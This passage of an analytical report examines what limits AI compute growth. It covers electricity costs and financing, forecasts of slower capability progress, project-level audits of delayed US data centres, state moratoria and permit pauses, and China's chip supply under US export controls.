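Companies can afford to pay a lot for power because chips cost so much more. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 GW of power capacity and cost $35 billion, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. If the buildings and equipment last five years on average, each gigawatt costs $6.4 billion a year before interest. A 1 GW site that runs at 80% of its capacity uses about 7 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. At $80 per MWh, roughly what American factories pay, the electricity costs $560 million a year.

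| Price of power ($/MWh) | Power bill ($ billion a year) | Total cost ($ billion a year) | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.56 | 6.96 | – |
| 120 | 0.84 | 7.24 | 4% |
| 160 | 1.12 | 7.52 | 8% |
| 240 | 1.68 | 8.08 | 16% |

Doubling the price of power therefore raises the total cost by about 8%. If the chips have already arrived, each month they sit idle wastes about $530 million of their working life, nearly as much as the higher power price would add in a year. Including interest would make the hardware more expensive and power a smaller share of the total, while longer-lived equipment would have the opposite effect.

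On-site power costs more than grid power mainly because the owner has to provide the reliability that a grid gets from thousands of generators. The power company VoltaGrid is installing 2.3 GW of gas engines for a data centre with 1.4 GW of computing equipment in Shackelford County, Texas. Most of the 0.9 GW difference is for cooling on hot days, but Pandey and colleagues attribute an extra 10–17% to spare engines for breakdowns and maintenance.

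A power plant for an off-grid site typically costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Holbrook and colleagues say that a company like Anthropic can earn this back in 20 days, because selling access to its models can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt a year at margins above 90%. That is a best case, and it applies only to a company that owns the models. SemiAnalysis earlier estimated that a cloud company that only rents out chips earned $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year at the end of 2025. At that rate, it would need five or six months of revenue to cover the plant, before paying for any chips.

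A more cautious estimate, from Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, also favours speed. It finds that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. That is about $5 billion per gigawatt, the full price of an on-site power plant. Energy prices and tax incentives matter less in its model than how soon a site gets power. This fits with ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America*, which finds that American data centres are much more cost-efficient than Chinese ones, even though China is often said to have cheaper electricity.

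But paying more may not work for every company at once. A laboratory that pays double for a turbine gets it before another buyer, but the number of turbines stays the same until factories expand. Willingness to pay raises total supply only if it brings in new producers or new kinds of equipment. That has happened to some extent, since 22 manufacturers now have large orders for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier.

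### How long the money can last

America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US output, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Worldwide, companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. If the American figure doubled every year, it would reach about a third of today's US output by 2030. Spending will have to slow long before then unless AI makes the economy much larger, so money will eventually limit AI scaling if nothing else does first.

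The companies have so far paid for much of this from their own profits. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, so growth depends more on lenders' and investors' confidence in AI. That confidence can rise or fall much faster than a turbine factory can expand.

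The laboratories' own spending is growing even faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Two more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic from an annual rate of about $40 billion to about $640 billion, nearly as much as all the big American technology companies combined are spending in 2026.

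### Which input is binding now

Many people in the industry say power is the main constraint on AI scaling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes AI as a power-limited industry, and Google's Sundar Pichai agrees. Asked what would do most to make more compute available, OpenAI's Sam Altman answered "Electrons", according to Knowledge Problem. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a severe short-term supply crunch and proposes new federal policies to end it.

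Each of these executives would benefit if others accepted the diagnosis. Nvidia's newest chips do more computing per watt than its older ones, so a customer short of power has a reason to replace chips that still work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would gain from faster approvals and from new power lines that other electricity customers helped pay for. SemiAnalysis also has an interest, because it sells data about on-site power. The claim may still be true, and many developers have backed it with billions of dollars in equipment orders. But the same companies would have less reason to complain publicly about a shortage that only their suppliers could fix.

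Epoch AI's staff have argued since December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, because companies that can afford the chips can also afford expensive power, and there are several ways to get it. For example, xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. The argument is strong on cost but weaker on time, because much of the equipment now has a waiting list, and a 1 GW site needs about seven times as much of it as xAI's did.

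The growth figures give some support to both sides. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3-fold growth a year), and the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months (about 2.3-fold). AI hardware has become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, which matches the difference. So more efficient chips have provided more computing for each unit of power, but most of the growth came from adding power. A hard limit on power should have slowed the growth of these records, but that growth hasn't slowed so far.

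Counts of idle chips and empty data halls would be more direct evidence of the bottleneck. If chips are piling up in warehouses, the limit is power or buildings. The limit is chips if finished halls with power stand empty. Companies rarely publish either count, and sales figures don't show how many chips are idle because they record when customers buy chips, not when they switch them on.

Which constraint binds probably also depends on the period. Developers of the large data centres that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush, so the shortage of grid power mostly affects later sites. Power is now the binding constraint for a developer that has chips on order but no grid connection. For the world as a whole, the output of memory and packaged chips limits how much AI computing capacity can be added, however much electricity is available. Investors decide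 how much companies can spend to get round either shortage.

### From slower compute to slower progress

More data centres matter for capability only if extra compute makes models better. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much METR's time horizon would suffer if compute grew more slowly. In their model, compute helps in two ways. Training compute improves models directly, and experimental compute produces better algorithms, which make each unit of training compute more effective. This gives

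growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + *k* × growth of experimental compute)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%, and *k* is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when experimental compute rises by 1%. They estimate γ at 0.454 and take *k* to be about 0.95, based on earlier work. If both kinds of compute rise by 10%, the horizon eventually lengthens by about 9%. Since γ and *k* are constant and the two kinds of compute grow together, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

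They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in size. A single value of γ explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95% after a correction for models trained on more or less data than was ideal for their size. However, the test covered only two families, and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models.

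The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its computing costs, which the press reported in September 2025. These imply that compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under that slowdown, the forecast is that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the past trend suggests. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones suffer longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

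The results are sensitive to the assumed benefit of more compute. If the levelling-off among the largest AI models is real, AI reaches 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference, as halving compute growth would then reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The forecast depends on the assumption that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues state that this rules out a software-only intelligence explosion. If automated researchers can replace experiments, as the first of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implied, a compute slowdown might cause little or no delay. The forecast therefore can't be used as evidence that compute is the bottleneck, because it assumes this.

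The historical data can't test the premise either. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, but so did spending and research staff, so the horizon's growth would look proportional to any of them. Separating their effects would require a period in which compute growth slowed and the others' growth didn't, or the reverse. Recent years provide weak evidence against proportional growth. Growth in the compute added worldwide each quarter fell from sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold, yet progress on Epoch AI's capability index sped up in 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. The evidence is weak because the leading laboratories may have escaped the slowdown by taking a larger share of the chips.

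Month-long tasks are also far longer than the tasks behind METR's original trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, points out that the horizon is tied to software tasks from a particular test suite, so the forecast dates may not apply to other work.

The model is still useful for estimating the size of a policy's effect, if one accepts its assumptions. If a reform permanently gave laboratories 20% more compute for both training and experiments, but didn't change how fast compute grows, the time horizon would eventually be about 17% longer than without the reform. When horizons double every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, that brings each milestone forward by less than two months. To bring milestones forward by years, a reform would have to keep compute growing fast after it would otherwise have slowed, by relieving each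 new shortage of chips, power or money as it appeared.

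## Project-by-project audits of delayed data centres

Permit files, utility filings and satellite images show how far individual sites have progressed, so they are better evidence of what delays construction than supply forecasts are. But analysts who track American projects still disagree about how many are late.

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Sightline Climate, a market research firm, expected about 12 GW of US data-centre capacity to open that year, although only about 5 GW was under construction. Within days, other outlets claimed that half of the year's data centres would be late or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) replied in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that over six months their own firm, SemiAnalysis, had changed its forecast by only about 1% for sites that the biggest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less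 than 5% for sites that developers build and rent out.

### Announced, expected and under construction

Much of the gap arises because analysts measure delays against different totals. Suppose developers announce 20 GW for a given year, an analyst forecasts that only half of it will open, and 9.8 GW does. More than half of the announced capacity failed to open on time, but the forecast was only 2% too high. A forecast can therefore stay stable even when many projects are delayed, as long as the forecaster expected the delays.

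Totals for new US data centre capacity differ more than tenfold. Modo Energy tracks 633 GW, according to Sunnucks in *Data center diaspora*, while Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, counted 56.7 GW under construction in November 2026. Developers can announce a campus before they have money, a customer or a power supply. Energy Abundance promised a 5 GW site with the first 300 MW in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no sign of construction in satellite images. They consider a project past its riskiest stage once it has at least two of land, a power source and the main permits.

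Only data centre capacity that would otherwise have opened matters for the speed of AI progress, so the collapse of a campus that nobody was going to finance does not slow it. A town that wants to know whether developers keep their promises should look at all announced projects, including those that were never likely to be financed.

Serious projects are often late too. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline found delays in more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025, while Sightline's database contained only nine cancellations. Rystad Energy, a consultancy that gives speculative projects little or no weight, expects slow construction to push nearly a third of its forecast US capacity for 2027–28 past the planned year.

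Many of these delays have nothing to do with regulation. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius and its developer planned to open 50 MW by September 2025 and 100 MW by the end of the year, but in mid-December the site had roughly 25 MW. Suppliers had delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took far longer than putting up the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW was ready early in 2026, after 10 or 11 months instead of the promised four. They still call that very fast by the industry's standards.

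Sightline and SemiAnalysis both sell data on these projects, and the SemiAnalysis article is partly an advertisement. It claims to have correctly predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026. But the article appeared in June, when the prediction matched CoreWeave's own guidance but couldn't yet be checked against the outcome. SemiAnalysis is probably right that Sightline missed a lot of construction, since it reports that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. But SemiAnalysis's satellite model is private, so outsiders can't check its total.

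### How the New Mexico campus slipped to 2029

Some delays come from permits. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are building a campus for OpenAI, called Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. It was publicly scheduled to open in the last quarter of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced the delay through state and federal filings and expect first power in 2029.

The campus was to run on its own two gas-fired plants so that it wouldn't have to wait for the grid. A plant that can emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year counts as a major source, which brings a longer review and stricter controls. The applicant asked for a limit of 248.90 tons of nitrogen oxides at one plant and 249.97 at the other. In December 2025 the state's environment department replied that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and that limits so close to the threshold would be unenforceable.

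In March 2026 the department moved its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing. It had received about 7,155 comments, and the applicant was about to change its plans anyway. The choice of turbines was also uncertain. The application for one plant listed 34 turbines from two manufacturers, depending on what the developer could buy.

Oracle withdrew both turbine applications on 27 April and applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, and these would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, over 90% less than the amount requested for the two turbine plants. The switch greatly eased the air-pollution problem, but the fuel cells would still need gas. All 400,000 dekatherms a day were to come through one pipeline that hadn't been built yet. That much gas could supply roughly 2.4 GW if the fuel cells turned half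 of its energy into electricity.

The pipeline company, Transwestern, had signed a contract to deliver gas by 15 August 2026. In January it applied for a fast form of federal approval meant for routine projects. In March the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate pipelines, protested that the state's historic preservation office hadn't signed off. Transwestern didn't get the sign-off within the 30 days allowed, so in May FERC opened a full review and asked for routes that avoided state land. Transwestern said in sworn filings that no workable alternative existed.

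If the state had approved the turbines in April as first planned, the campus would still have had no gas to run them. A faster air permit alone would therefore have saved no time, even though that permit had drawn thousands of comments. A faster pipeline decision alone would have helped only until the project needed another approval it lacked. Cleanview reported in November that most of the campus was under construction but that the gas plant's air permit was still pending. The incoming governor, Deb Haaland, has promised to hold any new permit for the project to the highest standards.

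The 2029 date is a forecast, and Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Even if the campus is late, the computing capacity might be delayed less, because Oracle or OpenAI could install the chips at another site if one has spare power.

### Why hundreds of moratoria delay so few projects

Local opposition more often takes the form of a moratorium, and counts of these vary even within a single month. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that at least 100 localities had an approved pause in late July. The news site The Information found more than 500 local bans that month, up from 300 in late June, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*.

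The lowest count, 76, comes from the National League of Cities. Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* notes that this count includes failed attempts but isn't exhaustive. Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* uses the station's own database of measures passed through September, some of which had already expired. Sunnucks's *Blue blowout* reports a tally of 372 moratoria and 43 permanent bans. Such totals depend on how many small towns the researchers searched and whether they removed old entries.

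They also treat very different measures as equal. Pauses range from 90 days to, in rare cases, five years. Hill County in Texas passed a one-year moratorium in May 2026 and rescinded it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) points out that most local pauses are meant to give officials time to write standards.

SemiAnalysis checked each project inside moratorium areas and found in October 2026 that three, with about 2.3 GW of the 21 GW in those areas, were likely to be late. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares this with the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027. The bans would therefore delay about 11% of the capacity in the areas they cover, equivalent to 6% of the capacity expected to open in 2027.

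According to the audit, most moratoria do not cover a project's site, do not apply to the permit it needs, or do not affect its timeline. For instance, a county's ban may not apply inside a city's limits, and a six-month pause may end before the developer needs approval. Denver's moratorium came too late to stop a data centre already under construction, though it has delayed two more buildings on the same site.

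Many bans also cover places where little construction was planned. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban, but the state had less than 5 MW planned. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, finds that bans are concentrated in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities are going to rural ones. The small effect of bans so far is therefore weak evidence of what they would do in the counties developers want most.

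According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, some developers also avoid bans by holding land in several places, withdrawing a proposal before a hostile vote and applying again in a friendlier county. If a project fails while equipment limits construction, total capacity may hardly change, because the next buyer in the queue takes its transformers and turbines. But the audit can't count sites that developers never propose because they expect a fight, or the extra cost of a second-choice location. SemiAnalysis also excluded the Texas permit pause, which affected far more capacity than any county ban.

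### The pauses in New York and Texas

In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. The governor's order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use at least 50 MW, while officials look for ways to address residents' concerns. Maine's governor had vetoed a moratorium bill because it didn't exempt one project with strong local support. A fixed-length pause causes the longest delay for a project that was about to receive its permit. A developer that wouldn't have applied until mid-2027 loses no time unless the state extends the order or adopts rules that its project can't meet.

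Texas paused two different approvals, which news reports often confuse. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking a connection to the state's main grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT responded the same day by halting its first group study of large power users, and stopped letting data centres of 75 MW or more switch on. The pause did not apply to sites under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that use only their own power, or parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

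On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. This pause covered sites with their own power as well, because they need permits for air pollution and for stormwater during construction. Two campaign groups found that the regulator's automated system was still issuing construction permits. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the regulator suspended those permits, closed its electronic filing system and told applicants to file on paper.

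Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November, and the regulator resumed issuing permits on 16 November. The first appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase Project*). Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* describes developers rushing to get approvals before the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January. But the 1,800 projects in that headline are requests to join the grid, and ERCOT had not announced an end to the grid pause as of 28 November.

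The return of permits did little for developers that also needed a grid connection, except let them start building sooner. Sites with their own gas plants could go ahead. Rystad Energy estimates that about half of the planned data centre capacity in Texas will be at sites that generate some or all of their own power, though those that also draw on the grid still have to wait for ERCOT.

On 3 December, ERCOT said that 95% of the projects in the audit had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). It plans to finish by 10 December and present its findings to the state's utility commission on 17 December.

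Estimates of the damage here also depend heavily on what they are measured against. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports an August warning from the research firm BNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 GW. That is more than half the Texas grid's record demand, and more than SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2027. The figure is better read as the planned demand that the audit could affect than as a forecast of computing capacity that would otherwise have opened on time.

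### What the elections put at risk

The November 2026 elections could extend these pauses. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from Republicans. Those states hold 37% of planned US capacity, as The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) calculates from Cleanview's data. Cleanview counts nine states where the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause, which together hold 158.6 GW, or 41% of planned capacity.

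Rystad Energy expects a new Texas pause to delay about 3 GW, less than a fiftieth as much. Its forecast explains most of the difference.

| Capacity planned for 2027–30 | GW |
|---|---|
| Announced in the US | 300 |
| Likely to open by 2030 | 121 |
| Likely to open but still without approval (16%) | About 19 |
| Delayed if Texas pauses permits until September 2027 | About 3 |
| Delayed if agencies are then slow to issue approvals | About 7 |
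| Delayed if the pauses last another year | More than 10 |

The third row assumes that Rystad's 16% applies to the whole period. In the table's worst case, the country would have about 170 GW installed at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, or 4% less. Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to open by the end of 2030.

Rystad counts a project as delayed if it starts at least three months late, and it assumes that every delayed project still opens. Its model therefore excludes cancellations, which would matter most over a decade. Rystad also assumes that Texas will write its new rules on time. Hinojosa wants a moratorium until the legislature passes protections, but Republicans still control the state senate, and the session ends on 31 May. If the two sides can't agree, the pause could last well beyond September 2027. Still, Rystad's few gigawatts are a more realistic estimate of the near-term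 effect than Cleanview's 41%, which includes projects that may never have opened and others that a pause may not cover.

The effect of the Texas and New York pauses will also take time to appear. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimate that roughly three quarters of the 33.8 GW of data centre capacity due in 2027 in the top 20 states is already under construction. Most of the 62.2 GW they expect in 2028 isn't, and they regard a long permit freeze in Texas as the biggest single risk to it. US capacity under construction grew by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, but that growth came before the pauses, so it isn't evidence that they were harmless.

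Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres, and by Cleanview's unofficial count the side that wanted limits won at least 36. The votes affect only 1.6 to 1.9 GW among projects of known size, and most of that may be a single 1.4 GW campus that Meta planned in Piqua, Ohio. Piqua's voters also removed their mayor and two other commissioners. Officials elsewhere who want to stay in office may now refuse projects that no ban covers, and those refusals would not appear in any of the counts of moratoria.

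### Attempts to speed up approval

Supporters of the industry want faster approvals. Anthropic's 2025 report *Build AI in America* recommended opening federal land to data centres, shortening environmental reviews and speeding up grid connections. Holding up Rystad's 3 GW for ten months would cost the owners around $12 billion, based on the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of what delay costs. There is little evidence on whether particular reforms would save any of that time.

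President Trump's July 2025 order told federal agencies to speed up reviews of large data centres and of the power plants, transmission lines and gas pipelines that serve them. But most sites are on private land, where counties decide on zoning and states usually issue the air permits. The order did cover pipelines like the one in New Mexico. FERC still opened its full review ten months later, after one state office had refused access to land and another had withheld its approval. More data centres were under construction a year after the order, but investment was also soaring, so the increase can't be credited to faster permits.

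Federal action on grid connections is more recent. In October 2025 the Department of Energy proposed standardizing deposits for grid studies and requiring large users to pay the full cost of the network upgrades they need. FXStreet (2026) reports that in June 2026 FERC made a preliminary finding that the rules of six regional grid operators were unjust and unreasonable for large users, and gave the operators 60 days to respond. ERCOT isn't among the six. Connecting a large site takes years, so any effect on capacity will be hard to see before the end of the decade.

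Texas tried to speed up serious projects by making grid connection requests harder to file. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study, disclose duplicate requests and accept disconnection in an emergency. They must also pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. According to Inside Climate News' *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas*, supporters wanted to remove unserious projects from the queue. If a developer requests power at five sites but intends to build at only one, the grid operator may plan for five times the actual demand.

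Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative requests began to slow after the law introduced these filters. The queue still grew from about 410 GW in April 2026 to 474 GW in August. A $100,000 fee is tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars that a 1 GW campus will cost. ERCOT's own requirement was much tougher. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large users had to provide security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW site, by 24 July to enter the first group study.

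In September ERCOT conditionally put 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in its top category and excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 GW from the study. Such sorting should let engineers focus on sites that will open. But Abbott ordered the audit ten days after the July deadline, and ERCOT stopped the study. Nobody has yet been able to observe whether a shorter queue connects serious projects faster.

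xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, built in 122 days, is the clearest case of a company gaining time by getting round a constraint. The company installed its chips in an empty factory and ran them largely on gas turbines. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, announced in May 2025 that a 150 MW grid substation was ready. If xAI had waited for it, most of the site would have started about eight months later. The turbines therefore gained xAI at most about 0.1 gigawatt-years of computing, which is a tiny amount nationally but may have mattered a great deal to a new laboratory trying to catch up.

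xAI treated the turbines as temporary equipment that didn't need an air permit, and opponents argued that the law required one. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025, after the site had been running for months. Residents, who already faced a high risk of cancer, feared that the exhaust would make their health worse, according to Brookings. A local group set up its own pollution monitoring, and the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI. The case shows that on-site power can save months. It doesn't show that the permit process would have cost xAI those months, because the company never waited to find out how long an approval before construction would have taken.

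### What residents are asked to accept

Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use, air pollution and noise. Bills could rise because a utility may have to build lines and power stations before a data centre opens. If the developer then cancels or leaves early, other customers may have to cover the remaining cost. Requiring developers to pay in advance protects residents and discourages speculative requests. From January 2027 Virginia will require large users to sign up for 14 years and provide security of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. That is about 5% of Epoch AI's estimate of the construction cost per megawatt at Amazon's Indiana site, so a developer with a customer can probably afford it. Rystad expects such rules to affect the industry for longer than the moratoria will, mainly by discouraging speculative projects.

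The benefits to a town are also uncertain. Six of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had been delivered by September 2026. Oracle representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs there, while The Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100. Kern reports that the city's sales tax revenue was up 34% through May, but that rents have risen by nearly 50%. Higher rents help landlords and hurt tenants, so the two groups could reasonably disagree about whether the campus should have come sooner.

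Neighbours often can't judge a data centre's effect on water or air because companies keep the figures private. When ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their answers on energy, water and noise, only six had agreed by 3 December. ERCOT thought some were worried about revealing exact locations, so it offered to publish only the county. Brookings argues that such secrecy feeds opposition, and that a moratorium will solve little unless officials use the time to collect data and negotiate with companies. Some places have negotiated without a ban. St Louis, Missouri, secured about $15 million in community benefits in return for supporting a proposed data centre.

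## Chip export controls on China as a test of scarce compute

American developers struggle to find sites and power for their chips, while Chinese developers are limited in which chips they can buy. The US government imposed these limits in 2022 and has since tightened them several times and loosened them twice. This makes China the closest thing there is to a test of how AI develops when compute is scarce, although the test has no control group.

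### What the rules restrict

The first broad rule, in October 2022, restricted chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over the following year. During that year, the rule barely reduced the arithmetic power that China could buy.

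In October 2023 US officials restricted those chips too and set a much stricter limit on processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15% of the processing power of its H200 but very fast memory. Fast memory matters most when a finished model is generating text, so the H20 was poor for training but arguably better than an H100 for serving users. China bought about 1.5 million of them before April 2025, when the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export them.

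The Trump administration lifted the H20 restrictions that July. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip* reports that in November 2025 the administration refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a weaker version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's leading generation of chips. A month later it agreed to sales of the older H200. Since January 2026 officials have reviewed H200 applications case by case. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and each chip has to pass through the United States for testing, where it incurs a 25% tariff.

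### Two openings that Beijing closed

Neither reversal restored the supply. China itself restricted imports of the H20, and Nvidia earned only about $50 million from the chip in a later quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025).

The H200 faced the same obstacle on a larger scale. Chinese firms had ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. In January the Chinese authorities limited purchases to special cases such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) quotes a source who called the policy "basically a ban for now".

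Washington, meanwhile, kept issuing licences, approving nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. But about 600,000 H200s ended up in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission, while several of the big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation in the quarter to 25 October, then announced in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

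A chip sold to China needs permission from both governments, so the stricter government limits the supply. US approvals were therefore a very poor measure of how many chips reached Chinese laboratories. Part of China's shortage in 2026 was Beijing's choice. It wants companies to buy Chinese chips, and was willing to give up some computing power in the short term to build an industry that doesn't need American permission.

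China's domestic chip industry has gained customers. Epoch AI found that Huawei became the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, after Nvidia's official exports paused in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026.

### Counting China's chips

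ChinaTalk's estimate, from April 2026, adds up four sources of supply in H100 equivalents, based on arithmetic speed alone.

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

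The total is about an eighth of the world's AI compute. A colleague at ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their known work and also got 2.8 million. This match gives the total only limited support, because he describes much of his method as guesswork.

Later totals are higher. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, put China at 4.6 million H100 equivalents in October and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Some of the increase is real growth, but the methods also differ, so comparing the earlier and later totals doesn't show how fast China's supply is growing.

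Smuggling is hard to count, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first starts from criminal charges and press investigations, which describe diverted or missing chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, allows for false or exaggerated allegations, and arrives at 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one probably sells, and gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two methods share some cases, so they are not fully independent.

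Customs records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening.

Renting chips was legal and simpler. The Biden administration had planned a worldwide licensing system that would have limited this, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Chinese companies could then use the best Nvidia chips in data centres they did not own. Alibaba and ByteDance moved training of their latest models to sites in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*.

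### Huawei's shortage of memory

Chinese factories can't yet make up for the missing imports. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are each much weaker, so they amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real share smaller.

The binding constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce worldwide and even scarcer in China. Only about 240,000 of this year's Huawei chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 430,000 depend on a stockpile of Samsung memory and on memory smuggled in 2025. Half of the total, 750,000 chips, use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Huawei sells these chips for the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the prompt, because that stage needs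 a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory speed. They are only a partial substitute because they don't do the rest of the job well.

A policy that gave Huawei plenty of memory would raise its output at first, but its weaker chips would then limit further gains. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 if Huawei relies on Chinese supply. Over the same period, it expects the amount of computing Nvidia gets from each gigabyte to grow from three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's total computing power. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's manufacturer does.

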